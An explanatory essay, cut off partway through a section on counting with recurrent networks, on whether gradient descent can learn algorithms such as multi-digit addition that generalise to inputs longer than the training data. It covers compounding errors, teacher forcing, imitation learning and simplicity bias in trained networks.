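# Whether gradient descent can learn algorithms that work far beyond the training data

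## What it means to learn an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input, however long. Schoolbook addition is one example. It starts at the right-hand column, adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the 1 if there is one, and moves one column to the left. The steps are the same for any number of columns, so a person who has learned them on three-digit numbers can also add fifty-digit numbers.

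Suppose a neural network learns from examples to add numbers of up to three digits, and is then given two fifty-digit numbers. It may have learned column addition, which should also work on the longer numbers, or a *shortcut* that gives correct sums only for short numbers. Answering correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data is called *length generalisation*, and researchers disagree about how far gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce it.

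### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its input is text split into *tokens*, which are units such as words or single characters. With one character per token, "128+367=" is eight tokens. The network uses the tokens and weights to compute a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token becomes the first digit of the answer and is added to the input, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

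Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For text the usual loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct token. It is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The average over the training examples is $L(w)$, a function of the weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and gradient descent moves every weight slightly the other way:

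$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats the update many thousands of times. Computing the gradient over the whole data set at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random sample, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes SGD as traditionally central to large-scale machine learning, where conventional gradient-based methods tend to fail. Popular variants such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately but work on the same principle.

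The loss $L$ depends only on the training sums, so two settings of the weights that give identical outputs on every sum of up to three digits have the same loss. This is true even if one adds fifty-digit numbers perfectly and the other gets them wrong. If training tends to end at the first setting, the reason must be the form of the network, the starting weights or the path the updates take.

### What ordinary learning theory covers

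The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the inputs seen in training. If both numbers come at random from 0 to 999, there are a million possible sums, and a network that has seen only some of them may do well on the rest. Statistical learning theory explains why. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out the standard account. Write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\mu$ for the distribution from which the examples come. The aim is a low expected loss,

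$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[\ell(z,\theta)],$$

but the developer can only measure the average loss on $n$ training examples. For any fixed $\theta$ and a well-behaved loss, the gap between the two is very probably of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or smaller. Further arguments extend this to the weights that training actually selects, so low error on enough training examples implies low error on fresh ones.

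But the fresh examples have to come from the same $\mu$. Fifty-digit sums have probability zero under the distribution just described, so a network could get them all wrong without changing $L_\mu$. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, point out that the existing theory for language models likewise assumes that test inputs follow the length distribution of the training inputs.

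The gap appears even when test inputs differ only slightly from the training data. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trained a tiny language model on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. The model got 92% of them right. Writing the same sums in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, reduced its score to 0.08%. Missing knowledge of digits cannot explain the drop, because the training data contained every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. Models can also fail at lengths below the longest training input. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) trained a model on sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers but left out the two-digit ones, and the model failed at two digits as well as at four.

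### Low average error and exact correctness

A learner can do very well on average without having the right rule. *Exact learning*, a notion that György and colleagues take from Dana Angluin's work of 1988, demands a rule that is right on every valid input. In place of the average over a distribution it puts the worst case over all inputs $x$:

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\,[\ell((x,y),\theta)]$$

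Here $y$ is a correct answer to $x$. In addition, each $x$ has only one correct answer. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $L^*$ is 0 for a perfect adder and 1 for anything else.

A shortcut for addition shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose a network determines whether a carry enters a column by using only the three columns to its right. If the digits in each of those columns sum to exactly 9, the carry depends on columns further right, and the network assumes there is none. This rule is always correct for numbers of up to three digits, because there are no columns further right. On two random fifty-digit numbers, it fails only if some column produces a carry and the next three columns to the left all sum to 9. This happens in about 2% of cases, so the shortcut would score about 98% on a test of random fifty-digit sums. But when 1 is added to a number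 made of fifty nines, the shortcut gets every digit wrong from the fifth from the right onwards.

Random examples can be a poor way to rule out such rules, even when the training distribution covers every input. György and colleagues compare the rules "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger" for a pair of $m$-bit numbers. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in a random pair with probability $2^{-m}$. Any learner therefore needs on the order of $2^m$ random pairs to tell the rules apart reliably, or about $10^{15}$ when $m$ is 50. With well-chosen examples, a set of at most 202 would be enough for $m=50$ if the learner is a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The set has to suit the learner, and György and colleagues expect a multi-layer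 neural network to do very poorly when trained on the same set.

They conclude that developers of systems meant to reason should aim for exact learning. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use a weaker standard, which is whether a network does well at lengths substantially beyond those in training. They neither expect nor observe perfect answers at arbitrary lengths, and they suspect that some decline in accuracy is unavoidable with noisy training, continuous weights and finite-precision arithmetic. Much of the disagreement about whether networks "learn algorithms" comes from people applying one of these standards to results obtained under the other.

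### Expressivity and learnability

An architecture is the fixed structure that a network's weights fit into. Its *expressivity* determines whether some setting of the weights adds numbers of any length, and *learnability* concerns whether training finds such a setting. Such a setting can exist without training finding it. For example, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved that recurrent networks can carry out any computation a computer can, but their proof builds the weights by hand and leaves open whether gradient descent would find them. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) stress this limitation in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*.

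Gradient descent may even move away from exact solutions. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Van den Broeck (2023) that started a network's weights at an exact solution to a logical reasoning problem. Further training on instances of that problem could make the solution inexact. The usual loss falls as the network assigns higher probabilities on the training examples, and weights with a lower loss need not be exact.

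Gradient descent can, however, reach an exact algorithm, at least under favourable conditions. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a network with 280 trainable weights to evaluate fully bracketed logical expressions, and trained it from random weights on expressions nested one or two levels deep. They write that the weights "snap into place", and the trained network evaluated longer and deeper expressions without error. Much of the algorithm was built into the design, though, which includes a mechanism for working out how deeply each symbol is nested and a loop that resolves one level at a time. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that training very large collections of infinitely wide two-layer networks can, with high probability, produce exact binary addition. Each of their training examples spells out one local rule, with 40 rules for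 ten-bit numbers, and a loop outside the networks applies the rules repeatedly and rounds the result at every step. Anyone who argues that small errors in the weights must compound with length has to account for these results.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A *recurrent network* reads its input one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. In the simplest form

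$$h_t = \phi(U h_{t-1} + V x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the current token written as a list of numbers, $h_{t-1}$ is the state so far, $U$, $V$ and $b$ hold the weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The same weights apply at every step, so the network can run on inputs of any length. Addition suits this design well. If the two numbers arrive column by column from the right, the state has to remember only one thing, whether there is a carry, and a correct rule for one column is a correct rule for fifty. The state is also the weak point, since any inaccuracy in it passes into the next step.

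The *transformer*, the architecture of today's large language models, has no such running state. Each token draws directly on other tokens through *attention*, for which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Trained weights turn each token into three lists of numbers: a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores each query against each key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns a token's scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into shares $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values weighted by these shares. In exact arithmetic, an irrelevant token's share can be tiny but never zero, and a longer input has more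 irrelevant tokens.

Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers usually add a *positional encoding*, extra numbers that mark where each token stands. Without it, 12 and 21 would be hard to tell apart. Real computers also work in *finite precision*, rounding the result of every operation to one of a limited set of numbers. Zhou and colleagues observe that, positional encodings aside, a transformer with fixed weights defines a function on inputs of every length, so its form does not rule out length generalisation. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it must produce a token. A long carry requires a loop, and a fixed stack of layers cannot run a loop an arbitrary number of times.

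### Chain of thought and teacher forcing

One way around this limit is a *chain of thought*, or scratchpad, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. For 128+367, Lee and colleagues essentially use these steps: 8+7 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 2+6+1 is 9, so write 9 and carry 0; 1+3 is 4, so write 4; the answer is 495. Each step needs only one column and one carry, and the model loops through the columns by writing one step after another.

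This does not guarantee length generalisation. Lee and colleagues trained a model on such scratchpads for numbers of up to three digits, then asked it to add 8465 and 3541. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, each a digit short, and added those correctly to get 1197. When the researchers supplied every intermediate step, so that the model only had to collect the digits, it answered 1206 instead of 12006. The model could still add single columns correctly when given longer numbers, but it dropped digits when copying the numbers and assembling the answer.

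Models learn scratchpads, and text in general, by *teacher forcing*, which means they predict each token of a training example from the correct previous tokens, even where they would have written something else. Researchers can test models the same way, and the score then measures how accurate each step is when everything before it is right. In ordinary use, the model works from its own output, including its mistakes, and the results can be very different. Shintani also trained a version of the small model on both layouts, and on the three-digit one it predicted 85% of characters correctly under teacher forcing but got only 44% of whole answers right.

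### Why length is the usual test

*Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) explains why arithmetic and similar tasks suit this research. The correct answer to any problem can be computed, difficulty can be measured, and new problems never run out. To keep the test fair, the paper's definition also requires that it use only elements and operations that occur in training. Fifty-digit addition meets this condition for a network trained on shorter numbers, because it uses the same ten digits and the same carry operation. Ito and colleagues also warn that "length" can mean different things. Adding two longer numbers is a different problem from adding a longer list of numbers, and a network may succeed at one and fail at the other.

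A shortcut that depends on inputs being short will fail on some inputs once they are long enough, but failures may be rare until the inputs are much longer. The three-column rule for carries is wrong on about 2% of random fifty-digit sums and more than a third of thousand-digit ones. Inputs chosen to be hard, such as a long row of nines plus 1, make it fail at much shorter lengths.

The first question for any task is whether training found the algorithm, which a high score at a single length beyond the training range does not settle. The second is how the errors grew with length, since a sudden collapse just past the training range suggests a different fault from a slow decline. The third is what removed the errors, if anything did: different training data, a different architecture, or a change of procedure such as a scratchpad or rounding at every step.

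## The argument that small weight errors compound, and the replies

A network can add three-digit numbers perfectly and still have weights that are slightly wrong for addition. One common argument against learned algorithms starts from such small errors. It has five premises:

1. Ideal weights exist, with which the network gives the right answer at every length.
2. Gradient descent on short inputs ends close to ideal weights but not on them.
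3. The difference in the weights causes a small error in every step of the computation.
4. The errors add up or multiply from one step to the next.
5. Longer inputs need more steps.

If all five hold, the answers become wrong beyond some length, and further training increases that length but doesn't remove the limit. The argument assumes, in gradient descent's favour, that training found the right procedure and lacks only precision. But training can go further wrong than this. In some counting networks the ideal weights do not minimise the loss, and a network trained to run programs can fit all its training data even though its controller is wrong.

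### Why training stops short of ideal weights

A recurrent network could add from right to left and store the carry as a number, which it treats as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. When the two digits in a column sum to 9, the incoming carry has to pass through unchanged. If the learned weights multiply it by 0.99 instead, a carry of 1 becomes 0.98 after two such columns in a row. Three-digit sums still come out right, so checking the answers to short sums cannot reveal the error. After 69 such columns the carry has fallen below 0.5, and the network loses it.

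The loss may still differ a little, since a carry of 0.98 can make the network slightly less confident than a carry of 1. But the pressure to correct this fades as training goes on. If only two tokens compete and the correct one's score leads by $m$, its probability is $p = 1/(1+\exp(-m))$, and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{dm} = -(1-p).$$

At $p=0.9$ the slope has size 0.1, and at $p=0.9999$ it has size 0.0001. If gradient descent acted directly on the lead $m$, then $m$ would grow like the logarithm of the number of updates, so each further unit of lead would take about 2.7 times as much training as the one before. The loss stays above zero at any finite lead, and training ends when the developer stops it.

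The random samples in SGD are a further obstacle because each gives a slightly different gradient, so with a fixed learning rate the weights keep jittering. A single weight with loss $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$ ends up fluctuating around the minimum with a variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2a)$. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ reduces the jitter. The jitter may also die away on its own in a task like addition, where each input has one right answer, because weights that fit every example confidently receive almost no gradient. Noise matters more for ordinary text, which can continue in many ways. Jitter that hardly affects single predictions can matter over a long run, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cites earlier work on this kind of amplification, *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*.

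### How errors grow inside a computation

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the network's state after $t$ steps and the correct state. The next step stretches or shrinks this gap by a factor of at most $L$. It also adds a new error of at most $\delta$, which is the error the step would make if it started from the correct state. Together these give

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \delta,$$

and, starting from no error,

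$$e_t \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}).$$

If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $\delta/(1-L)$. If $L$ equals 1, the bound is $\delta t$, which grows linearly with the number of steps. If $L$ is above 1, the bound is $\delta(L^t-1)/(L-1)$, which grows exponentially.

An error of 0.5 in the stored carry is enough to turn a 1 into a 0. The table applies the bound to a long row of columns that each sum to 9.

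| $L$ | Bound after 3 columns, $\delta=0.01$ | Bound reaches 0.5 at, $\delta=0.01$ | Bound reaches 0.5 at, $\delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.027 | never (ceiling 0.1) | never (ceiling 0.01) |
| 1 | 0.030 | column 50 | column 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.033 | column 19 | column 42 |

After three columns the three networks are almost indistinguishable, so training on three-digit sums does little to favor one over another. Making each step ten times as accurate extends the safe range tenfold when $L$ is 1, but only from 19 columns to 42 when $L$ is 1.1.

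An $L$ below 1 does not guarantee success, because the ceiling must also be below the point at which the answer changes. The network that multiplies the carry by 0.99 has $L=0.99$ and, for a carry of 1, $\delta=0.01$. Its ceiling is therefore $0.01/0.01=1$, well above 0.5, and the carry shrinks toward 0.

The bound also describes the worst case. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and with $L=1$ and $\delta=0.01$ their typical total after $t$ steps is at most about $0.01\sqrt{t}$, which reaches 0.5 after 2,500 columns. But a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its errors are often in the same direction, as they are when it multiplies by 0.99.

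### Rounding and the margin

Suppose a program outside the network rounds the stored carry to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, after every column. Any error below 0.5 then disappears before the next column begins, so the network only has to get each column right to within 0.5, however many columns there are. The addition system of Back de Luca and colleagues relies on this kind of rounding in its outer loop.

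A network can also learn to do something close to rounding. For columns that sum to 9, let the new carry be

$$c_t = \sigma(20\,c_{t-1} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is almost flat at both ends. With $b=-10$, an incoming error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00001, so $L$ is tiny near 0 and near 1. Any $b$ between about $-16$ and $-4$ keeps a 1 above 0.5 and a 0 below it forever. The ideal weights here fill a whole region, which gradient descent can reach without hitting any particular point, so the premise that training only gets close to ideal weights fails.

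This remedy suits a state with a few discrete values. A fixed network with the usual nonlinearities can have only a limited number of flat stretches, so an unbounded quantity, such as a count, can still drift.

Language models round whenever they write, because they turn a set of scores into a single token. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the exact scores have no further effect on the text. The margin is the correct token's lead in score over the highest-scoring alternative. If the margin would be 4 with ideal weights and the errors change it by less than 4, the model writes the same token as an ideal model, and the next step starts from text with no error in it. Within a step, errors can grow only through a transformer's fixed number of layers, although a longer text also gives attention more irrelevant tokens to average over. An error can still occasionally exceed the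 margin. The model then writes a wrong token, and rounding makes it as definite as a correct one would have been.

### How errors grow across written steps

From here on, $e$ without a subscript is the per-step error rate, the probability that a written step is wrong. If that probability is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

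The probability that all $n$ steps are correct, $(1-e)^n$, falls to one half at $n = \log 2 / (-\log(1-e))$, which is about $0.693/e$. With an error rate of 0.001 that is 693 steps, and with 0.000001 it is about 693,000. A model with a thousandth of the error rate can therefore run for about a thousand times as many steps at the same risk. For 99% reliability, the limit is about 10 steps at the higher error rate and 10,000 at the lower.

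The best-known advocate of this argument is the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who presented it in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave at Harvard while working at New York University and Meta. On a slide, he called models that write one token after another "doomed". If $e$ is the probability that any token takes the model "outside of the set of correct answers", he calculated the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as $(1-e)^n$. He concluded: "This diverges exponentially. It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." The formula assumes that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month.

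Fridman asked whether a model's answers might tend toward the truth, since it is well represented in the training data. LeCun answered that fine-tuning might cover 80% of what people ask, but the remaining possible prompts are too numerous for any training set to cover. This argument is about inputs unlike the training data, not about accumulating errors. Whether a fifty-digit sum counts as such an input depends on whether the model learned the general rule.

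The Decoder reported a later debate in which LeCun again criticized token-by-token prediction. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown, pointed out that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. These examples show that a model can complete a long chain of reasoning, but a few successes are not enough to tell how its error rate changes as the chain gets longer.

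### The older result on imitation learning

Robotics researchers met the same problem before it arose in language models. In *behaviour cloning*, a learner trains on recordings of an expert by predicting the expert's action in each situation. As with teacher forcing, the learner practises only in situations that result from correct behaviour, but must later act in those its own behaviour produces.

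Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the learner guesses that choice wrongly with probability $\epsilon$, then over a task of $H$ steps its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

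The square comes from summing the expected losses over every step where the first mistake could happen. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most about $\epsilon$. If it never recovers, it can lose the reward for that step and all later steps, up to $H-t+1$ in total. Summing over $t$ gives $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected loss is about 5 steps' worth of reward. If the learner recovered immediately from each mistake, the loss would be 0.1.

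The quadratic law and LeCun's exponential describe the same process at different stages. If mistakes are never repaired, the learner is still on track after step $t$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. Summing these probabilities over $H$ steps gives the expected number of steps on track, which falls short of $H$ by about $\epsilon H^2/2$ when $\epsilon H$ is small. On longer tasks the shortfall approaches $H$, because almost every run fails early.

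One way to limit the damage is to train the learner on the consequences of its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations that result, and trains on the answers. Methods of this kind can keep the expected number of mistakes close to linear in the length of the task. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

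Whether this helps depends on the task. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a guarantee in which $\mu H$ replaces $H^2$, where $\mu$ limits how much a single wrong action can hurt performance if the expert takes over afterwards. If most mistakes are easy to repair, $\mu$ is small. But in some tasks mistakes can't be repaired, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case even a learner that can query the expert does no better than behaviour cloning.

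Behaviour cloning can also avoid the quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses learners trained with the log loss, as language models are, and obtains guarantees that need not worsen as the task gets longer. These guarantees apply when the demonstrations are as long as the task. A learner trained on ten-step demonstrations has not seen what happens late in a thousand-step task. The result therefore weakens the claim that learners must fail at long tasks, but it does not show that they will succeed at lengths beyond the training data.

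### Whether errors are independent

The Stanford blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions needed to apply $(1-e)^n$ to a real model: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery after a mistake.

Independence matters less than it seems. Let $e_i$ be the probability that step $i$ is wrong when all the earlier steps were right. By the ordinary rules of probability, with no assumption of independence,

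$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

If the error rate after a correct history, $e_i$, is at least some fixed positive number $e$ at every step, the probability of getting all $n$ steps right is at most $(1-e)^n$, so it falls at least exponentially with $n$. The decisive question is whether the error rate stays above such a floor. Teacher forcing measures this rate.

If errors are correlated, the chance of success can stay high however long the run is. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten and has an error rate of 1% per step on the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.001 per step, so the simple formula predicts a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. The actual chance is just over 90%, and it never drops below 90%, because the model always completes the nine easy problems, which account for almost all the long runs without an error.

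For an algorithm with a few local rules, the error rate can be zero. A column of an addition has 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. A model that handles all 200 correctly in every position, and always picks its highest-scoring token, makes no mistakes. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, every wrong token has some chance of being chosen. Part of the error rate in LeCun's formula can therefore come from random sampling, and the rest from cases where the model gives a wrong token the highest score. Those cases are harder to rule out for longer numbers, because the model also has to find the right column among more digits.

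Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea of a uniform error rate. They divide the tokens of a text into $k$ *key tokens*, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine. In their model

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as context accumulates, and $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$. If $k$ grows like $\log n$, reliability falls as a power of $n$. If $k$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, reliability falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If $k$ stops growing, they expect reliability to level off.

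There is little evidence that $k$ grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a finding by Fang and colleagues (2024) that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With an error rate of 1% on key tokens and none elsewhere, the chance of a flawless text falls to one half after about 770 tokens, compared with 69 if every token were a key token. Reliability levels off only if errors on ordinary tokens also become rare fast enough for their expected total to stay finite. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

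Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They take this as evidence against uniformly compounding errors, but voting can also help when errors do compound uniformly. If 30% of the attempts succeed and the failures scatter over many different wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote, even though each attempt's chance of being correct decays exponentially with its length.

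Their distinction fits prose better than arithmetic. An essay depends on a limited number of decisions, with many words between them that are hard to get wrong. In a fifty-digit sum, every digit of the answer depends on two particular digits far back in the text, so almost every token is a key token and $k$ has to grow with length. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also argues that the loss of reliability depends on the task, and that correlations between output tokens determine how fast reliability falls.

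### Whether mistakes are final

A model that can repair its mistakes behaves very differently. Miranda proposes comparing the simple formula with a process that has two states, on track and off track. If a model leaves the track with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track after many steps settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and a recovery rate of 0.01, the probability of being correct levels off at about 91% as length grows, while the formula without recovery gives almost zero at great lengths. Miranda proposes the comparison as an experiment but reports no data.

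Chains of thought give some reason to expect recovery. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by the essayist Gwern that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a correct final answer then rises partway through the text, which refutes the claim that each added token can only lower it. The argument does not show that models recover often enough in long computations. The two-state process also has to return to the true state of the computation, which is harder than returning to sensible prose.

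A model also has to learn how to recover from its errors. Published chess books rarely misstate a position and then correct it. If a model trained on them writes that a queen has left the board when it has not, it will most likely continue the game without that queen. Grammar is easier because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences, and a model can learn from them to ignore its own. On this reasoning, models should recover better in the kinds of writing where people make and correct their mistakes in public than in those where authors remove them before publication. Training a model on its own corrected errors, as DAgger does, would narrow the difference.

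A more mathematical version of the worry uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and its training text. If this averages $D$ per token, then a typical output of $n$ tokens is about $\exp(nD)$ times less probable as training text than as model output. Long outputs are therefore of a kind that the training data hardly covers. But an improbable output can still be correct. Two good proofs of one theorem can share few sentences, because a proof's correctness depends on whether each step follows from the ones before it.

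A checker can help a model recover from errors that it could not recover from alone. Miranda gives Lean as an example, a program that verifies mathematical proofs and rejects invalid steps so that the model can go back and try again. If a checker catches 99% of wrong steps, an error rate of 0.001 per step falls to about 0.00001, and the length at which half of runs succeed rises from 693 steps to about 69,000. The chance of success still decays exponentially with length unless the checker catches every error. In written addition, a wrong digit stays in the answer unless the format allows revision, so without a way to go back and try again, the model may recover too late.

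### Whether training favours general programs

All of this assumes that training has found roughly the right procedure, but there is some reason to expect it to do better. A general rule for addition can be shorter than a list of special cases for short numbers. If training favours simple functions, it may arrive at the general rule even though both have the same loss on short sums.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested where such a preference might come from by comparing two probabilities. The first is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at a particular function $f$ that fits the training set $S$. The second is the Bayesian posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$. If you draw weights at random, without training, and keep only the draws that get every training example right, the posterior is the share of those draws that compute $f$. For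 a fixed training set, it is proportional to how much of the space of weights computes $f$.

Mingard and colleagues estimated the SGD probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. Networks with randomly drawn weights would almost never fit the training set, so they estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The tasks were yes-or-no classifications of images, film reviews and radar data, and the networks included recurrent ones. The two probabilities agreed closely. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and strongly favoured simple functions with few errors on new data. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mostly from how weights map to functions, and that SGD, batch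 size and learning rate make smaller differences.

The experiment has an important limit for length generalisation, because Mingard and colleagues define a function by its answers on a fixed test set from the same source as the training data. With 100 test images, a function is a row of 100 zeros and ones. If a test contained only short sums, a perfect adder and an adder that fails beyond three digits would count as the same function. Louis (2024), one of Mingard's co-authors, separates two hypotheses in this work: that the map from weights to functions favours simple ones, and that SGD behaves almost like Bayesian sampling. He reports the conjecture that small departures from Bayesian sampling hardly affect which function training finds, because the preference for simple functions is so large. This is plausible for functions that differ on many test images, but less plausible for functions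 that differ only on inputs outside the test.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out in full. It considers every possible program and gives shorter ones higher prior probability. This preference follows from counting. If the first 20 bits determine what a 1,000-bit program does, the other 980 are free to take any value, so $2^{980}$ programs of that length do the same thing. A program that needs 30 bits has $2^{970}$ versions, about a thousandth as many. In a neural network, weights that do not affect the output may act like the free bits. If so, simple functions would fill more of the space of possible weights.

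Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, turns this comparison into a bound on prediction error. The title refers to singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in neural networks, and algorithmic information theory, to which Solomonoff induction belongs. Bushnaq considers a learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a region of weights of volume $V$, predicts a yes-or-no label for each input, sees the right label, and updates by Bayes' rule. Let $w^*$ be any weights in the region, and let $V(w^*,\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights whose log-probabilities differ from those of $w^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ on every possible input. Measured in bits, the learner's total error on $n$ inputs then satisfies

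$$\text{total error} \le (\text{total error of } w^*) + n\epsilon + \log_2\frac{V}{V(w^*,\epsilon)}.$$

This is because the learner averages the predictions of all the weights, and those that imitate $w^*$ make up a fixed share of the average from the start. The size of that share limits how badly the learner can do. The proof does not assume that the inputs come from a distribution, so it also covers a learner that sees a million short sums and then only long ones, a case where ordinary learning theory gives no guarantee.

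The guarantee limits only the total error, so the error on the first long input can still be large. Suppose the last term is 1,000 bits, the tolerance term is negligible, and $w^*$ is perfect. The learner loses at least one bit each time it gives the right label a probability below one half, so it can do this at most about 1,000 times. But all 1,000 mistakes could come on the first 1,000 long inputs, after the learner has made none on the short ones. The bound also assumes that the learner is shown the right answer after each long input, which doesn't happen in a test of length generalisation.

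Compounding errors also affect the last term, because the nearby weights have to behave like $w^*$ on every input, including the longest. If each step shrinks old errors enough, as in the carry network with $b$ between $-16$ and $-4$, a whole region of weights can do so and the term stays finite. If errors add up with $L=1$, a weight that affects every step needs a precision of about $1/T$ for inputs of $T$ steps, which takes about $\log_2 T$ bits, or 20 bits for a million steps. With $L=1.1$, the number of bits can grow by 0.14 per step, to about 140,000 for a million steps. A function that is simple to describe in words can therefore take many bits to specify in weights.

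The main objection to applying the bound to real networks is that the bound assumes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner considers all possible settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent has a single setting and changes it a little at a time. It can reach a solution only along a path on which the loss gives it some direction. There may be no such path to a short program. Critics often cite parity, the task of determining whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The results of Mingard and colleagues are some evidence that the difference matters little in practice, but they come from classification tasks in which useful partial solutions exist. Mingard and colleagues also note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian learning using a different approximation for networks of finite width.

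Whether volume in the space of weights tracks program length is also uncertain. Bushnaq thinks that a program can probably imitate a network with little overhead, but that the reverse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He found the reverse hard to prove even for networks that can run general programs, such as recurrent networks and transformers with a chain of thought, because it was difficult to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation. Running time is another difficulty, because a short program can run for a very long time, and a network that has to answer after a fixed number of operations may need a great many weights to reproduce it.

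## Counting with recurrent networks

Computer scientists write $a^nb^n$ for the set of strings, such as aaabbb, that have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To check a string, a program adds 1 for every a, subtracts 1 for every b, and tests whether the result is 0 at the end. The procedure is as simple as column addition, but the count has no upper limit, so a fixed network cannot round away small errors in it as it can with a carry.

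### A counter with a small leak

The simplest recurrent network for this task has a single cell that starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} \pm 1,$$

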